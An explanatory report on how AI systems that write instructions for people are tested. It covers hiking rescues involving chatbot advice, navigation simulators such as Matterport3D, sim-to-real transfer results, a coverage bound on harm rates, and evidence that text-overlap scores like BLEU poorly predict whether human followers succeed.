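# Testing AI systems that write instructions for people: simulators, annotators and what must be re-tested before deployment

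## Agents that write instructions for people, and how they are tested

An instruction-generating agent is an AI system that writes instructions for a person, called the follower, to carry out, such as directions through a building or the steps of a repair. Unlike agents that work through software or a robot arm, it affects the world only if a follower does what the text says, and the follower may get lost or hurt if the text is wrong. Developers have mostly tested such agents in simulated environments, with a few dozen paid people as followers or with a program in their place. People already act on AI-written instructions in places where a mistake can injure them, so whether good results in these tests justify releasing an agent to the public is now a practical question.

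At 3 a.m. on 30 August 2026, three novice hikers left their camp at 8,400 feet on Mount Shasta, in Northern California, for the summit. They had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, for information about the route and what to pack. *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (ABC News, 2026) gives the account of the sheriff's office, which said Gemini had advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required". The men reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, and started down in the dark. An hour into the descent they phoned the dispatcher for directions. One of them fell and injured his knee, and the group strayed off the route into a steep drainage called Mud Creek Canyon. They spent the night there, and Forest Service rangers reached them in the morning.

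It is less clear how much of this Gemini caused. The only evidence of its advice is the hikers' own account, and Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, said that "it wasn't terrible information" and that the men had also made bad decisions on the climb (Jefferson Public Radio, *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue*, 2026). A case like this also doesn't show how often such things happen. Mother Jones' *Using AI to plan backcountry trips Is getting people into big trouble* (2026) reports that Meyers's office averages a dozen rescues a year and that 2026 looks like an average year. It also reports that the share of Grand Teton visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 per cent in about a year, while Wyoming, where the park is located, had 312 search-and-rescue calls for the year so far, against 466 in all of 2025. Rescues also attract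 more press when a chatbot is involved. Stories about a 16-year-old whom a helicopter crew took off a ledge in British Columbia went viral because he had planned his trip with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, though he later said that he had also used Google Maps and a hiking app.

Route directions are only one kind of AI-written instruction, but they are the kind in which a wrong phrase most directly sends someone to the wrong place. In July 2026 two Lithuanian hikers in the Polish Tatras asked an AI tool for a shortcut to the Valley of the Five Polish Lakes. It proposed the Świnicka Ławka, which is climbing terrain rather than an ordinary tourist trail, according to naTemat's *Zapytali AI o trasę w Tatrach. Skończyło się interwencją śmigłowca TOPR*. The hikers reached a point where they could not go on or turn back, and a rescue helicopter took them off unhurt. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's hiking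 advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland* identifies the tool as ChatGPT, citing another outlet; naTemat does not name it. For comparison, more than fifty people needed the same rescue service in the first days of that July, according to Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026).

Instructions for a physical task, such as wiring a plug, assembling a bed or dressing a wound, must give the steps in the right order, because a correct step at the wrong time can do as much damage as a wrong step. The goal is to get an object into a particular state, which is harder to check than whether someone has reached a position on a map.

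People may follow health advice at home for months with nobody watching. In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT, changed his diet, and arrived in an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, as Live Science recounts in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. According to the case report, quoted by 404 Media in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide "after consultation with ChatGPT". That phrase leaves unclear whether ChatGPT recommended the swap for food or the man applied an answer about something else to his diet.

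Indoor navigation has the most fully documented tests, partly because it is easy to test. The researcher knows the right route in advance, and a computer can measure how far from the goal the follower ended up.

### The standard navigation test

Navigation researchers call the agent that generates instructions a speaker model. The current pairing of speaker and follower comes from *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018), in which both are programs. The speaker turns routes into words, and the follower turns words into routes. S(w | r) is the probability that the speaker assigns to the wording w given the route r, and F(r | w) is the probability that the follower assigns to the route r given the wording w.

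What Fried and colleagues wanted was a better follower program, and the speaker was a means to that end. It wrote synthetic instructions for new routes, which gave the follower more material to train on. It also helped with the choice of a route. The follower program proposed up to 40 candidate routes for an instruction, and the system picked the one with the highest value of

S(w | r)^λ × F(r | w)^(1 − λ),

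where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the speaker gets. The best results came with λ close to 1. In other words, the system did best when it chose almost entirely by asking which route would most probably have led the speaker to produce that wording.

Later researchers had people follow the instructions. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2024) did this in *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors* to test HEAR, a system that marks suspected errors in its own instructions. Their description of the task is a good guide to the standard test.

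The test begins with a route through a building. The speaker model receives the route as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, r = (o₁, a₁, …, oₗ, aₗ). Each observation is a set of colour images of the view from one location, and each action is a move to another location. The model outputs a sequence of words, such as "Walk past the couch and turn right", followed by a sentence about where to stop. The follower gets this instruction but not the route. It starts at the beginning of the route in a simulated copy of the building, reads the instruction, looks around, moves, and stops where the instruction seems to end. The researchers compare that end point with the end of the intended route. They repeat this over many routes, usually with several followers for each, and average the results.

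The simulated building usually comes from Matterport3D, a photorealistic simulator made from images of real residential buildings. The follower jumps between fixed viewpoints. In the version that Fried and colleagues used, the follower program receives a full panorama at each viewpoint, divided into 36 view angles, and either moves to one of a few neighbouring viewpoints or stops. The environment lists the possible moves, leaving out any direction blocked by a table or other obstacle.

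The routes and example instructions come from Room-to-Room, a dataset built on Matterport3D. It has 7,189 paths, which have 5 to 7 viewpoints each and are about 10 metres long on average. People wrote three instructions for every path, about 21,500 in total, averaging 29 words each. A speaker model learns from these pairs of paths and instructions, and researchers set some paths aside for testing.

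Researchers summarise a test with two numbers. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the follower stops within 3 metres of the goal. The navigation error is the distance between the follower's final location and the goal, and researchers usually report its average. Suppose five followers stop 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 metres from the goal. The success rate is 60 per cent and the mean navigation error is 4 metres. If the last follower had stopped 8 metres away, the mean error would fall to 3 metres but the success rate would stay the same, because it doesn't measure how badly people get lost. Three metres is also a generous margin on a 10-metre route, since it can include both a landing and the first few steps of the staircase below it.

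Researchers can also examine the instruction itself for hallucinations, which in this literature are phrases that do not match the route or scene they describe. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds by the repair each needs. An intrinsic hallucination needs to be replaced, as when the instruction sends the follower past the reception desk and out of the door on the right, but the door on the intended route is on the left. An extrinsic hallucination needs to be removed because nothing on the route corresponds to it. In their example, the speaker model correctly describes a walk through an office and out again, then adds a sentence about entering a hallway and turning left, a path that does not exist in the building.

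Of the 40 instructions they inspected from their own speaker model, 67.5 per cent contained at least one hallucination, and 20.9 per cent of all object and direction phrases were hallucinations. They built the model on T5, a language model from around 2020, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a current system would hallucinate. The two categories of hallucination should stay useful for longer. The Mount Shasta rangers also met a man at a trailhead whose AI-generated map showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain, which is a visual example of an intrinsic hallucination.

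A count of hallucinations covers only phrases that are present, so it misses omissions that matter for safety. An instruction that leads someone down a staircase without mentioning the missing handrail contains no hallucination. Most of what went wrong on Mount Shasta (too little food and water, and no turning back at noon) seems to be of this type. A checker who compared Gemini's route description with the mountain phrase by phrase might have found no errors.

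### Effectiveness and safety

An agent is effective if its followers reach their intended destination. It is safe if acting on its instructions rarely enough leads to a harm event, meaning an injury or a recorded near miss that results from the instruction. The standard metrics directly measure only effectiveness. Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that they assessed performance solely by how close users came to the true final location, which leaves out what happened on the way.

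That scoring rule would count the Mount Shasta trip as a success, because the hikers reached the summit, which was their goal, with zero navigation error. The problems were their arrival time, 7 p.m. on Sunday, and what they had with them. The two hikers in the Tatras did not reach their valley, but stronger climbers might have crossed the same passage. The metric would then have rated the instruction as good, even though the tool had sent people who asked for a shortcut onto climbing terrain.

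Failure can also be harmless. A follower who turns into the wrong bedroom of a simulated flat counts against the speaker model, but in a real flat the same mistake would waste a few seconds. Another visitor to Mount Shasta camped in a prohibited area and told the rangers she had done so because ChatGPT said she could. There is no report that she was harmed.

The success rate still has some merit as a rough proxy for safety, because people who get lost stay exposed for longer and end up in places that nobody chose for them. In the statement carried by ABC News, the sheriff's office said that serious accidents and deaths on the hikers' route happen when people lose their way and wander into more dangerous terrain. A speaker model whose instructions get fewer people lost would probably prevent some of these. But this argument covers only harm from leaving the intended route. If the route itself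 is hazardous, clearer instructions lead more people into the hazard, and injuries could rise along with the success rate.

### Four kinds of validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is said to measure. Success rate is a good measure of whether people arrive, but a much weaker measure of safety, for the reasons just given. A result has external validity if it holds for people, places and conditions outside the study. A success rate from paid adults at a computer may not hold for a visitor with a suitcase in a hospital corridor.

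The distinction between relative and absolute validity is especially useful for simulators. A test has relative validity if it ranks systems or conditions in the same order as real use would, and absolute validity if it gives the same values. Suppose speaker model A scores 70 per cent in the simulator and 50 per cent in real buildings, while B scores 60 and 40. The test ranks them correctly but overstates both scores by 20 points, so it has relative but not absolute validity.

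A developer choosing between two agents only needs to rank them correctly. A decision to release an agent normally depends on an absolute level, for instance that fewer than one walk in some large number ends in an injury, and a ranking cannot supply that. However, if the new agent would replace one whose record in real use is known and acceptable, evidence that the new one ranks better might be enough, provided that the ranking is by harm and that the two agents would serve the same people in the same places.

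### From the study to the release

The step from "it worked in the study" to "it is safe to release" is really several inferences in a row:

1. The score reflects the system and not the luck of the draw. Other routes and other followers from the same pool would have given a similar number.
2. What the study's followers did, whether they were paid annotators or a program, is what the eventual users will do. Users may be older or in more of a hurry, or may trust the instruction more than they should.
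3. Behaviour in the simulator carries over to a real building, in absolute terms if the decision depends on a level of harm.
4. A high score means little harm. This is the question of construct validity, and no number of successful arrivals answers it unless somebody also recorded what happened along the way.
5. The product that people receive is the system that the researchers tested, with the same model and the same interface, and people use it for the same sort of task.

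The conclusion depends on all five inferences. A developer who is 90 per cent confident in each, and who treats them as independent, should be about 59 per cent confident that all five hold. They are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A larger study of the same design helps only with the first inference. Testing ten thousand people paid to follow instructions in the same simulated flats would give a very precise success rate, but the developer would know no more about injuries in real buildings.

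## What a simulated environment leaves out

Matterport3D is a panorama simulator. Each of its fixed viewpoints is a spot where somebody took a 360-degree picture with a camera on a tripod. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) reports about 117 viewpoints per building in the Room-to-Room data, with an average move of 2.25 metres from one to the next.

The pictures then become a graph, in which each node is a panorama with its camera coordinates and an edge between two nodes means a person could walk from one to the other. The simulator's makers found the edges by tracing straight lines between camera positions at several heights and checking whether anything in a 3D reconstruction of the building blocked them. They then reviewed the results by hand, adding or removing edges according to whether they thought a person could get past.

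When the follower jumps along an edge of the graph, the simulator replaces one image with another. Krantz and colleagues list three assumptions in this setup. First, the follower knows the layout in advance, even in a building it has never entered, because the available moves show which directions lead somewhere. Second, movement always succeeds, even if furniture stands between the two viewpoints. Third, the follower receives its exact location and heading at every step. These assumptions are still in use. In the graph version of the task, the navigation system in *P³Nav* (2026) receives its current position and picks the next one from neighbours that the simulator supplies.

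A person who follows instructions on a screen doesn't see coordinates but gets much of the same help. "Turn left after the sofa" is ambiguous in a room with two openings on the left. If the simulator has a viewpoint in only one of them, the follower can take only that one, and gets it right without noticing that the instruction was poor.

The graph can make the task much easier. A program that picks a random direction, goes straight ahead and stops, without reading the instruction, succeeds in 16.3 per cent of attempts on the graph. When Krantz and colleagues made a similar program move through the same kind of building in small steps, it succeeded in about 3 per cent, because it kept running into things. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, but a gap of this size suggests that some successes in a panorama simulator depend little on the instruction.

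### Effects on success and on harm

The table lists the main aspects of walking through a building that a panorama simulator leaves out. The entries are arguments about what could happen, because nobody has measured most of these effects for people following AI-written instructions.

| Left out | Possible effect on the success rate | Harm event that the test cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Moving people and vehicles | Too high: nobody stands in front of the landmark or makes the follower step aside | A collision with a hospital bed, a forklift truck or another walker |
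| Changed furniture and doors | Too high: the sofa in the instruction is always where the photograph shows it | A fall over an object that arrived after the scan |
| Stairs and wet floors | Small, since people can usually reach the goal anyway | A slip, or a fall down a staircase that the follower crosses in one click |
| Poor light | Too high: the photographs show every landmark clearly | A missed step or a low beam |
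| Noise | Too high for spoken instructions, which the follower may mishear | An alarm or an approaching vehicle that the follower does not hear |
| Fatigue | Too high: a 10-metre route is over before anyone gets tired | A stumble late in a long walk, or a bad decision to carry on |
| Time pressure | Either way: travellers hurry, but so do annotators who earn a fixed fee per task | A fall while running, or a shortcut through a restricted area |
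| Positioning errors | Too high: the follower always starts at the right spot, facing the right way | A correct instruction carried out from the wrong door |
| Cost of a wrong turn | Either way: free mistakes allow people to explore, but also to be careless | Entry to a loading bay, a building site or a road |

The bias in the success rate does not always flatter the speaker model. A walker in a real corridor can read a small sign, hear the lift or ask somebody, and keeps a sense of direction that a person at a screen may lose after each jump. Some real users would therefore find their way with an instruction that failed in the simulator. (Others would do worse because some test interfaces include a button for checking whether they have arrived, which no corridor has.)

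Any error in a simulator's measure of harm is an underestimate. A follower at a desk cannot slip or get hit by a trolley, so the test records no injuries whether or not the instruction is safe. The absence of injuries in simulated trials is therefore not evidence of safety. The test could still record near misses, such as a follower clicking through a door marked "no entry", but only if the photographs show the hazard and somebody counts the event.

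### Simulators with continuous movement

Krantz and colleagues built an alternative in which the follower moves freely through a 3D reconstruction of the same buildings. Each step covers 25 centimetres and each turn 15 degrees, so an average route takes about 56 actions instead of the four to six jumps needed on the graph. The follower sees only what is in front of it, is not given its position, and can get stuck against furniture. Their best program reached the goal in 32 per cent of attempts in new buildings, while the better programs on the graph at the time managed close to 50 per cent. They concluded that the assumptions built into the graph may have inflated the earlier results.

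Only 77 per cent of the Room-to-Room routes were walkable in the reconstruction. Some of the others ran through holes where the scan had failed, but some were blocked by a chair or a closed door that somebody had moved between one photograph and the next. Krantz and colleagues give no separate count for these blocked routes, so the share may be small. Still, things moved even during the scan, and a released agent may have to work from pictures that are months old. The check also treated the walker as a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres across. A gap that lets this cylinder through may be too narrow for a wheelchair or an adult with a suitcase.

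Later simulators add physics. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents VLN-PE, a simulator where humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots have to cope with collisions and keep their balance. The success rate of programs from the simpler continuous simulator dropped by about a third in VLN-PE. VLN-PE also counts falls. Robots guided by NaVid, a navigation program built on a large video model, fell in 8.6 per cent of attempts in new buildings, and those guided by most of the other programs fell in 14 to 23 per cent. These rates reflect how well the walking software keeps a robot upright, so they don't indicate how often people fall. But they show that a simulator can record something close to a harm event if it is designed to.

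Stairs get less attention as simulators become more realistic. In the panorama version, climbing a staircase takes a click or two. Wang, Xia and colleagues removed every route with stairs because their robots' walking software could not handle stairs reliably. That was reasonable for a study of robots, but stairs are one of the first places to look for injuries among people following instructions.

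Most speaker models have been built for simulators that limit movement to a graph of fixed viewpoints. In *VTInstructor*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first system to write route instructions from first-person video in a continuous simulator. To test it outside simulation, they ran it on 50 room-tour clips from YouTube and had three annotators rate the instructions. The system averaged 4.35 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how easily someone could follow the instructions, against 2.29 for GPT-5.4. This is decent evidence that the system can handle images of real homes and offices. But nobody walked any of the routes, and the annotators judged each instruction against still frames from the clip.

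### From the simulator to a real building

The best way to measure what a simulator leaves out is to copy a real building and run the same test in the building and the copy. Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, with a robot following the instructions. They scanned Coda, a shared office space of 325 square metres, and turned the scan into a simulator made of panoramic images. Annotators wrote four instructions for each of 37 routes, and other annotators followed them on a screen. The researchers dropped the instruction with the worst result on each route, which left 111. A program trained to follow instructions in the Room-to-Room buildings attempted all 111 in the simulated office, and then a small wheeled robot controlled by the same kind of program attempted them in the real one.

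In the simulator, the program succeeded on 62 of 111 instructions (55.9 per cent). The rate fell to 52.0 per cent when the researchers replaced the simulator's photographs with pictures from the robot's cheaper camera and retrained the program to tolerate the difference in colours. The robot itself succeeded on 52 instructions (46.8 per cent) with a map of the office and a copy of the simulator's graph, and on 25 (22.5 per cent) without them.

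So most of the loss came when the robot no longer had the graph and had to work out for itself where it could go next. The drop of 9 points with the map is encouraging for a robot that stays in one well-mapped building, but it was measured in a single office with a single program, under favorable conditions. To isolate the effect of the simulator, the researchers ran every test in daylight, put the furniture back in its original position before each evaluation, and chose a space without personal clutter. The drop would probably have been larger on an ordinary working day, with bags on the floor and "the blue chair" in another room.

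The robot's behaviour along the way is more relevant to safety than any of its success rates. With the map, it covered 1.3 kilometres without a collision. Without the map, it hit a table and a chair, and once tried to drive down a spiral staircase. The staircase attempt could not have happened in the simulated office, because the researchers had removed six viewpoints on stairs or above furniture, where the robot could not go.

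The robot's paths also differed from the simulated ones even when the success rates were similar. Anderson and colleagues compared paths using a similarity score on which 1 means an identical path. Two simulator runs, one with the original photographs and one with photographs from the cheaper camera, scored 0.78 against each other. When the robot had the map, its paths scored only 0.44 against the matching simulator run, although the success rates were 5 points apart. A developer who wanted to know which dangerous spots followers would pass could not have learned this from the simulated paths.

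More recent programs do much better in simulation, but they still do worse in the real world. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, put two current systems on a wheeled robot and tested them in ten real scenes. One picks a nearby point, and conventional mapping software steers the robot there. This system had a success rate of 66 per cent on the standard simulated test and 51 per cent in the real scenes. The other converts camera images directly into movements, and its success rate fell from 61 to 22 per cent.

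The simulator ranked these two systems correctly, so on this evidence it has relative validity. But the stronger system led by only 5 points in simulation, compared with 29 points in the real scenes. A developer who saw only the simulated scores might have chosen the weaker system because it needs only an ordinary camera. The comparison is less controlled than the one in Coda, because the simulated scores come from a standard benchmark with other buildings. Part of the drop in scores could be due to harder scenes.

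Even a simulator's ranking of programs can be wrong. VLN-PE lets researchers dim the lights. In bright light, NaVid, which uses only colour images, succeeded in 22.4 per cent of attempts in new buildings, while an older, much smaller program that also uses a depth camera succeeded in 18.8 per cent. At the night-time setting, NaVid dropped to 10.0 per cent and the older program only to 17.4 per cent. A test in bright light would therefore have picked the wrong program for a building that people use after dark. Relative validity depends on missing conditions not affecting one program far more than another, as darkness did here.

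### Whether the robot results apply to people

Robots lose much of their accuracy to problems that people do not have. One of the places where the robot in Coda failed was a passage between two bookshelves, which anyone with normal sight could see without a map. NaVid's success rate fell to 5.8 per cent in a laboratory scene rendered with a newer technique, and Wang, Xia and colleagues suspect the cause was a kind of image noise that people would not notice. Where such problems are the cause, the robot figures overstate how much accuracy human followers would lose in moving from a screen to a building.

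But unlike a robot, people get tired, look at their phones, arrive late, and sometimes trust an instruction more than their own eyes. The robot trials can't show how much this matters. The 9-point drop in Coda is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for human followers, and subtracting it from a speaker model's simulated score would not give a sound estimate for real users.

Annotators at a screen reached the goal on 93 per cent of the 111 Coda instructions. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Anderson and colleagues had used the same screen results to discard the worst instruction on each route. They came close to being able to measure what the simulator changes for people, since they had a real office, a faithful copy of it, and instructions that people could follow in both. If a few dozen people had walked the 37 routes, with a random half of them in the office and the other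 half on a screen, the difference between the groups would have measured this directly. To test a speaker model in the same way, the researchers would only have needed to replace the human-written instructions with generated ones.

Another design has the same people find their way in a virtual and a real place and checks whether those who do well in one also do well in the other. A strong correlation would support using a computer game to assess a person's sense of direction. It would be weaker evidence for testing instructions in a simulator, because it would show that people rank similarly in both places, but not that instructions do. The correlation would also be the same if everyone did 20 points worse in the real place, so the study would have to report both success rates, and preferably which routes caused the difference.

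Descriptions of objects need the same check. In a tidy scan, "the chair by the window" may identify a single chair. The real room may have four chairs by the window at lunchtime, and the follower sees them from a different height and angle than the tripod-mounted camera recorded. Training on the scan doesn't teach a speaker model to add the detail that would identify the right chair.

### Driving simulators

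Driving researchers have long relied on simulators because mistakes on a real road can kill. The usual defence of simulators is relative validity. People may drive faster in a simulator than on a road, because a crash can't hurt them and, in a fixed seat, they don't feel braking push them against the belt. But if this affects two dashboard designs equally, the simulator can still show which is better.

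*User interface for in-vehicle systems with on-wheel finger spreading gestures* (Lee and Yoon, 2020) compared a conventional centre console with a system that shows a menu in front of drivers and lets them operate the radio and air conditioning with their hands on the wheel. In a simulator test with 32 people, drivers responded to emergencies about 20 per cent faster with the new system, and there was no significant difference in how well they held their speed and lane.

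The simulator's ranking is useful for choosing between the two designs, but estimating how many crashes the new one would prevent also requires actual response times on the road. Suppose drivers take 1 second to respond in the simulator, where they expect something to happen, and 1.5 seconds on a real road. A 20 per cent improvement would save 0.2 seconds in the simulator and 0.3 on the road, or 5.6 and 8.3 metres of travel at 100 km/h. The simulator would therefore underestimate the benefit by a third, even if it ranked the designs correctly.

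The closest case to an instruction-generating agent is an AI driving coach. In *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning*, Gopinath, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a system on about seven hours of recordings of professional instructors teaching 14 people to drive on a race track in California. The system tracks the car's motion and gives short spoken instructions, such as to brake or keep left. The researchers then rebuilt the track in a fixed simulator and recruited 15 people, seven of whom drove with the coach and eight without. Everyone had two practice laps, eight training laps and two final laps without coaching. The researchers told them to stay on the track, keep below 90 mph, aim for a good lap time and interpret the instructions as they saw fit.

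Both groups' lap times improved. The coached group improved faster early on but was only marginally ahead by the final laps. Coached drivers also stayed within the track limits more of the time, which would matter for safety on a real track, where a car that leaves the track at speed can hit something. The researchers call these results preliminary, and with seven people in one group, a single talented driver could account for much of the difference.

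The study also demonstrated the system in an instrumented Lexus on a race track, where it gave instructions in real time, so the software works outside the simulator. But Gopinath and colleagues do not report lap times or track departures for learners in that car. The evidence that the coach helps people therefore depends on the simulator having at least relative validity for coached and uncoached driving.

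The ranking of coached and uncoached drivers could reverse in a real car, as the ranking of the navigation programs did in poor light, because listening to an instruction takes attention. Drivers in a simulator have some to spare, since nothing bad can happen. In a real car near its limits, with the tyres sliding and the driver frightened, the same voice could distract at the worst moment. Fear would then impair the coached group more than the uncoached one. But a frightened beginner might instead benefit more from a calm voice. A trial on a real track, at lower speeds and with an instructor in the car, could settle whether the ranking holds.

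### The coverage bound

Even a simulator that was perfectly accurate for the conditions it reproduces would leave the other conditions untested. A simple calculation gives the size of this gap.

Let q be the share of real journeys that take place under conditions the simulator reproduces, and let h be the rate of harm events on those journeys. Let u be the rate on all the others. The overall rate H is the weighted average of the two:

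H = qh + (1 − q)u.

The simulator provides no information about u. It is a rate, so it has to lie between 0 and 1, and putting in these two values gives the limits for H:

qh ≤ H ≤ qh + (1 − q).

Suppose the simulated conditions cover 80 per cent of real journeys and the harm rate on those is 0.5 per cent. The overall harm rate is then at least 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004, if none of the remaining journeys causes harm, and at most 0.004 + 0.2 = 0.204, if all of them do. That range runs from 0.4 per cent, or one harm event in 250 journeys, to 20.4 per cent, or about one in five.

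The upper limit assumes that every journey with a wet floor or a crowd ends in an injury or a near miss, so it is a worst case rather than a forecast. Running more simulated trials does not narrow the gap between the limits, which is always 1 − q. To guarantee an overall rate below 1 per cent in this example, the simulated conditions would have to cover about 99.5 per cent of real journeys, and more than 99 per cent even if the harm rate in those conditions were zero.

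Coverage that high is hard to reach, because a journey is not covered if it contains even one condition that the simulator lacks. If ten such conditions each occur on 3 per cent of journeys, independently of one another, only about 74 per cent of journeys (0.97 to the tenth power) will have none of them.

A developer can narrow the range by making and defending an assumption about u. If the other journeys are at most k times as dangerous as the covered ones, the upper limit becomes h(q + k(1 − q)). With k = 10 in the example above, that is 0.005 × (0.8 + 2), or 1.4 per cent, which seems a more sensible figure to argue about than 20.4 per cent. The value of k has to come from accident records, trials in real buildings or somebody's judgement, because the simulator can't supply it. Whoever approves the release should know which source was used.

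For a panorama simulator, h is unknown too. The test cannot produce an injury, so it gives no harm rate, even for dry floors and good light. Unless the developer gets h from another source, the limits for H are 0 and 100 per cent.

The same calculation is much less troubling for effectiveness. If 70 per cent of followers reach the goal in the covered conditions, and those conditions make up 80 per cent of journeys, the overall success rate lies between 56 and 76 per cent. Many developers could accept that range for an agent whose failures only waste people's time. The uncovered fifth of journeys matters more for harm, because an acceptable harm rate is so low that harm in those journeys alone could far exceed it.

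### What simulators are good for

Many questions about instructions can be answered without a harm rate. In a simulator, a team that wants to know which of two wordings gets more people to the right door can show both to followers on identical routes in identical light, so that only the wording differs. This is hard to arrange in a real building. When Anderson and colleagues photographed Coda from the same positions on three different days, differences between the pictures alone changed the program's success rate by one or two percentage points.

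Simulators are also easy enough to rerun whenever the agent changes. The lighting tests in VLN-PE ran three programs under three kinds of light on about 1,350 routes in new buildings, for a total of roughly 12,000 attempts, while each full evaluation on the robot in Coda covered 111. Simulators save less when the followers are human, since people must be paid in either setting, but nobody has to book a building or bring a hundred visitors to it. A developer who updates a model every few weeks could realistically repeat an on-screen test with each new version, but few would repeat a full on-site trial that often.

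A bad result in a simulator is usually more informative than a good one, because a good result only means that the instructions work when nearly everything else is in the follower's favour. If an instruction sends people left where the route goes right, they will end up in the wrong room in the simulator, and real conditions such as a wet floor or a crowd would not correct the mistake. Real signs and helpful strangers would get some followers back on route, so a poor score does not prove that the agent would fail in use, but it is a good reason to fix the agent before anyone takes it into a building.

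In a continuous simulator, a researcher can place a hazard on the route, such as a spill at the foot of a staircase, and expose people to it without risk. This may be the most valuable use of a simulator for safety, and panorama simulators cannot offer it because their pictures are fixed. Some followers would get an instruction that mentions the spill at the start, some would get the warning just before the stairs, and some would get no warning. The researcher could count how many in each group walk through the spill. People at a desk have little reason to avoid a simulated spill, so all three counts would probably be higher than in a real building. Their order could well be right, though, and the developer could use it to decide where in the instruction to put the warning.

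## Text scores, raters and software in place of a human follower

Many tests that use a simulator in place of a real building also replace the person following the instructions, since human followers cost money and need about a minute for each route. Developers use four main substitutes: a score for how closely an instruction matches one that a person wrote, a rating from somebody who judges the instruction, a program that tries to follow it, and a language model that plays the user in a conversation. Developers can rely on a substitute only to the extent that its results predict what people do with the same instructions. For navigation, there is fairly good evidence about how well the substitutes predict this.

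### Text-overlap scores

A text-overlap score compares a generated instruction with one or more reference instructions that people wrote for the same route. It is calculated from the words alone, without checking them against the route or the building. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the generated words and short word sequences also occur in a reference. ROUGE measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases. SPICE compares the objects mentioned in each text, their attributes and the relations between them.

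Scores based on word overlap can rank a wrong instruction above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Turn left at the sofa and stop by the door". "Turn right at the sofa and stop by the door" sends the follower the wrong way, but 9 of its 10 words (90 per cent) match the reference. "Take a left when you reach the couch, then wait next to the doorway" is correct, but only 3 of its 14 words (21 per cent) match. Adding a warning also lowers the score. If the agent repeats the reference exactly and adds "Mind the wet floor", 10 of 14 words (71 per cent) match, which is lower than for the wrong turn. BLEU-4, which combines sequences of one to four words, also scores the wrong turn (0.78) above the instruction with the warning (0.68).

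Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) thoroughly checked these scores against human followers in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*. (This is Ming Zhao, not the Zhao who led the HEAR study.) They had 37 English-speaking annotators follow instructions in Matterport3D buildings, with three followers for each instruction and 11,886 attempts in all. Some instructions came from two speaker models, Speaker-Follower (by Fried and colleagues) and the later EnvDrop. Others came from Crafty, a program that fills in sentence templates using a list of the objects in each scene. Annotators wrote a further set, and the researchers damaged copies of these in three ways: they swapped direction words such as "left" and "right", swapped objects such as "bedroom" and "bathroom", or removed, repeated or reordered phrases.

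The table shows the results for 340 new routes in buildings that the speaker models had seen during training. The followers themselves gave the ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Instructions | Success rate (%) | Rating | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 75.1 | 4.25 | 9.9 | 21.0 |
| Human, phrases removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6 | 3.85 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Human, directions swapped | 58.9 | 3.67 | 8.2 | 19.4 |
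| Human, objects swapped | 51.3 | 3.33 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7 | 3.83 | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| Crafty | 43.6 | 3.48 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3 | 3.64 | 23.3 | 18.7 |

The two speaker models scored more than twice as high as the human writers on BLEU-4, yet fewer than half of their followers reached the destination. Style probably explains this mismatch. The speaker models were trained on the Room-to-Room instructions, which also served as the references, and wrote instructions of similar length. The new human instructions averaged 54 words, nearly twice the length of the references. So BLEU largely measured whether two texts came from the same pool of writers.

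The seven rows make 21 pairs. BLEU-4 ranks the instructions with the higher success rate first in 11 of them, about what chance would give, and SPICE does so in 16. Zhao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using Kendall's τ, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total (with an adjustment for ties). A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They also included the two speaker models' results in unfamiliar buildings, for a total of nine systems. The 90 per cent confidence interval for τ with the success rate ran from −0.22 to 0.39 for both BLEU-4 and CIDEr, and was no better for ROUGE and METEOR. They concluded that these four scores are ineffective for navigation instructions and recommended SPICE for choosing between systems when references exist.

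Even SPICE should be used with some caution, because the interval for its correlation with the success rate (−0.06 to 0.61) includes zero. The evidence is firmer for a stricter measure that gives less credit for a success if the follower took a detour (0.44 to 0.78). But SPICE still ranks EnvDrop above the human instructions with swapped directions, and its correlation with success for single instructions was close to zero. A developer could use it to compare two agents over hundreds of routes, but not to decide whether a particular instruction is fit to send.

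Success also fell when the speaker models described buildings that were not in their training data, from 47.7 to 42.3 per cent for EnvDrop and from 42.3 to 35.8 per cent for Speaker-Follower. The models' BLEU-4 scores fell by only about one point. Zhao and colleagues collected no new human instructions for those buildings, so it is unclear how much of the fall in success comes from weaker instructions and how much from harder routes.

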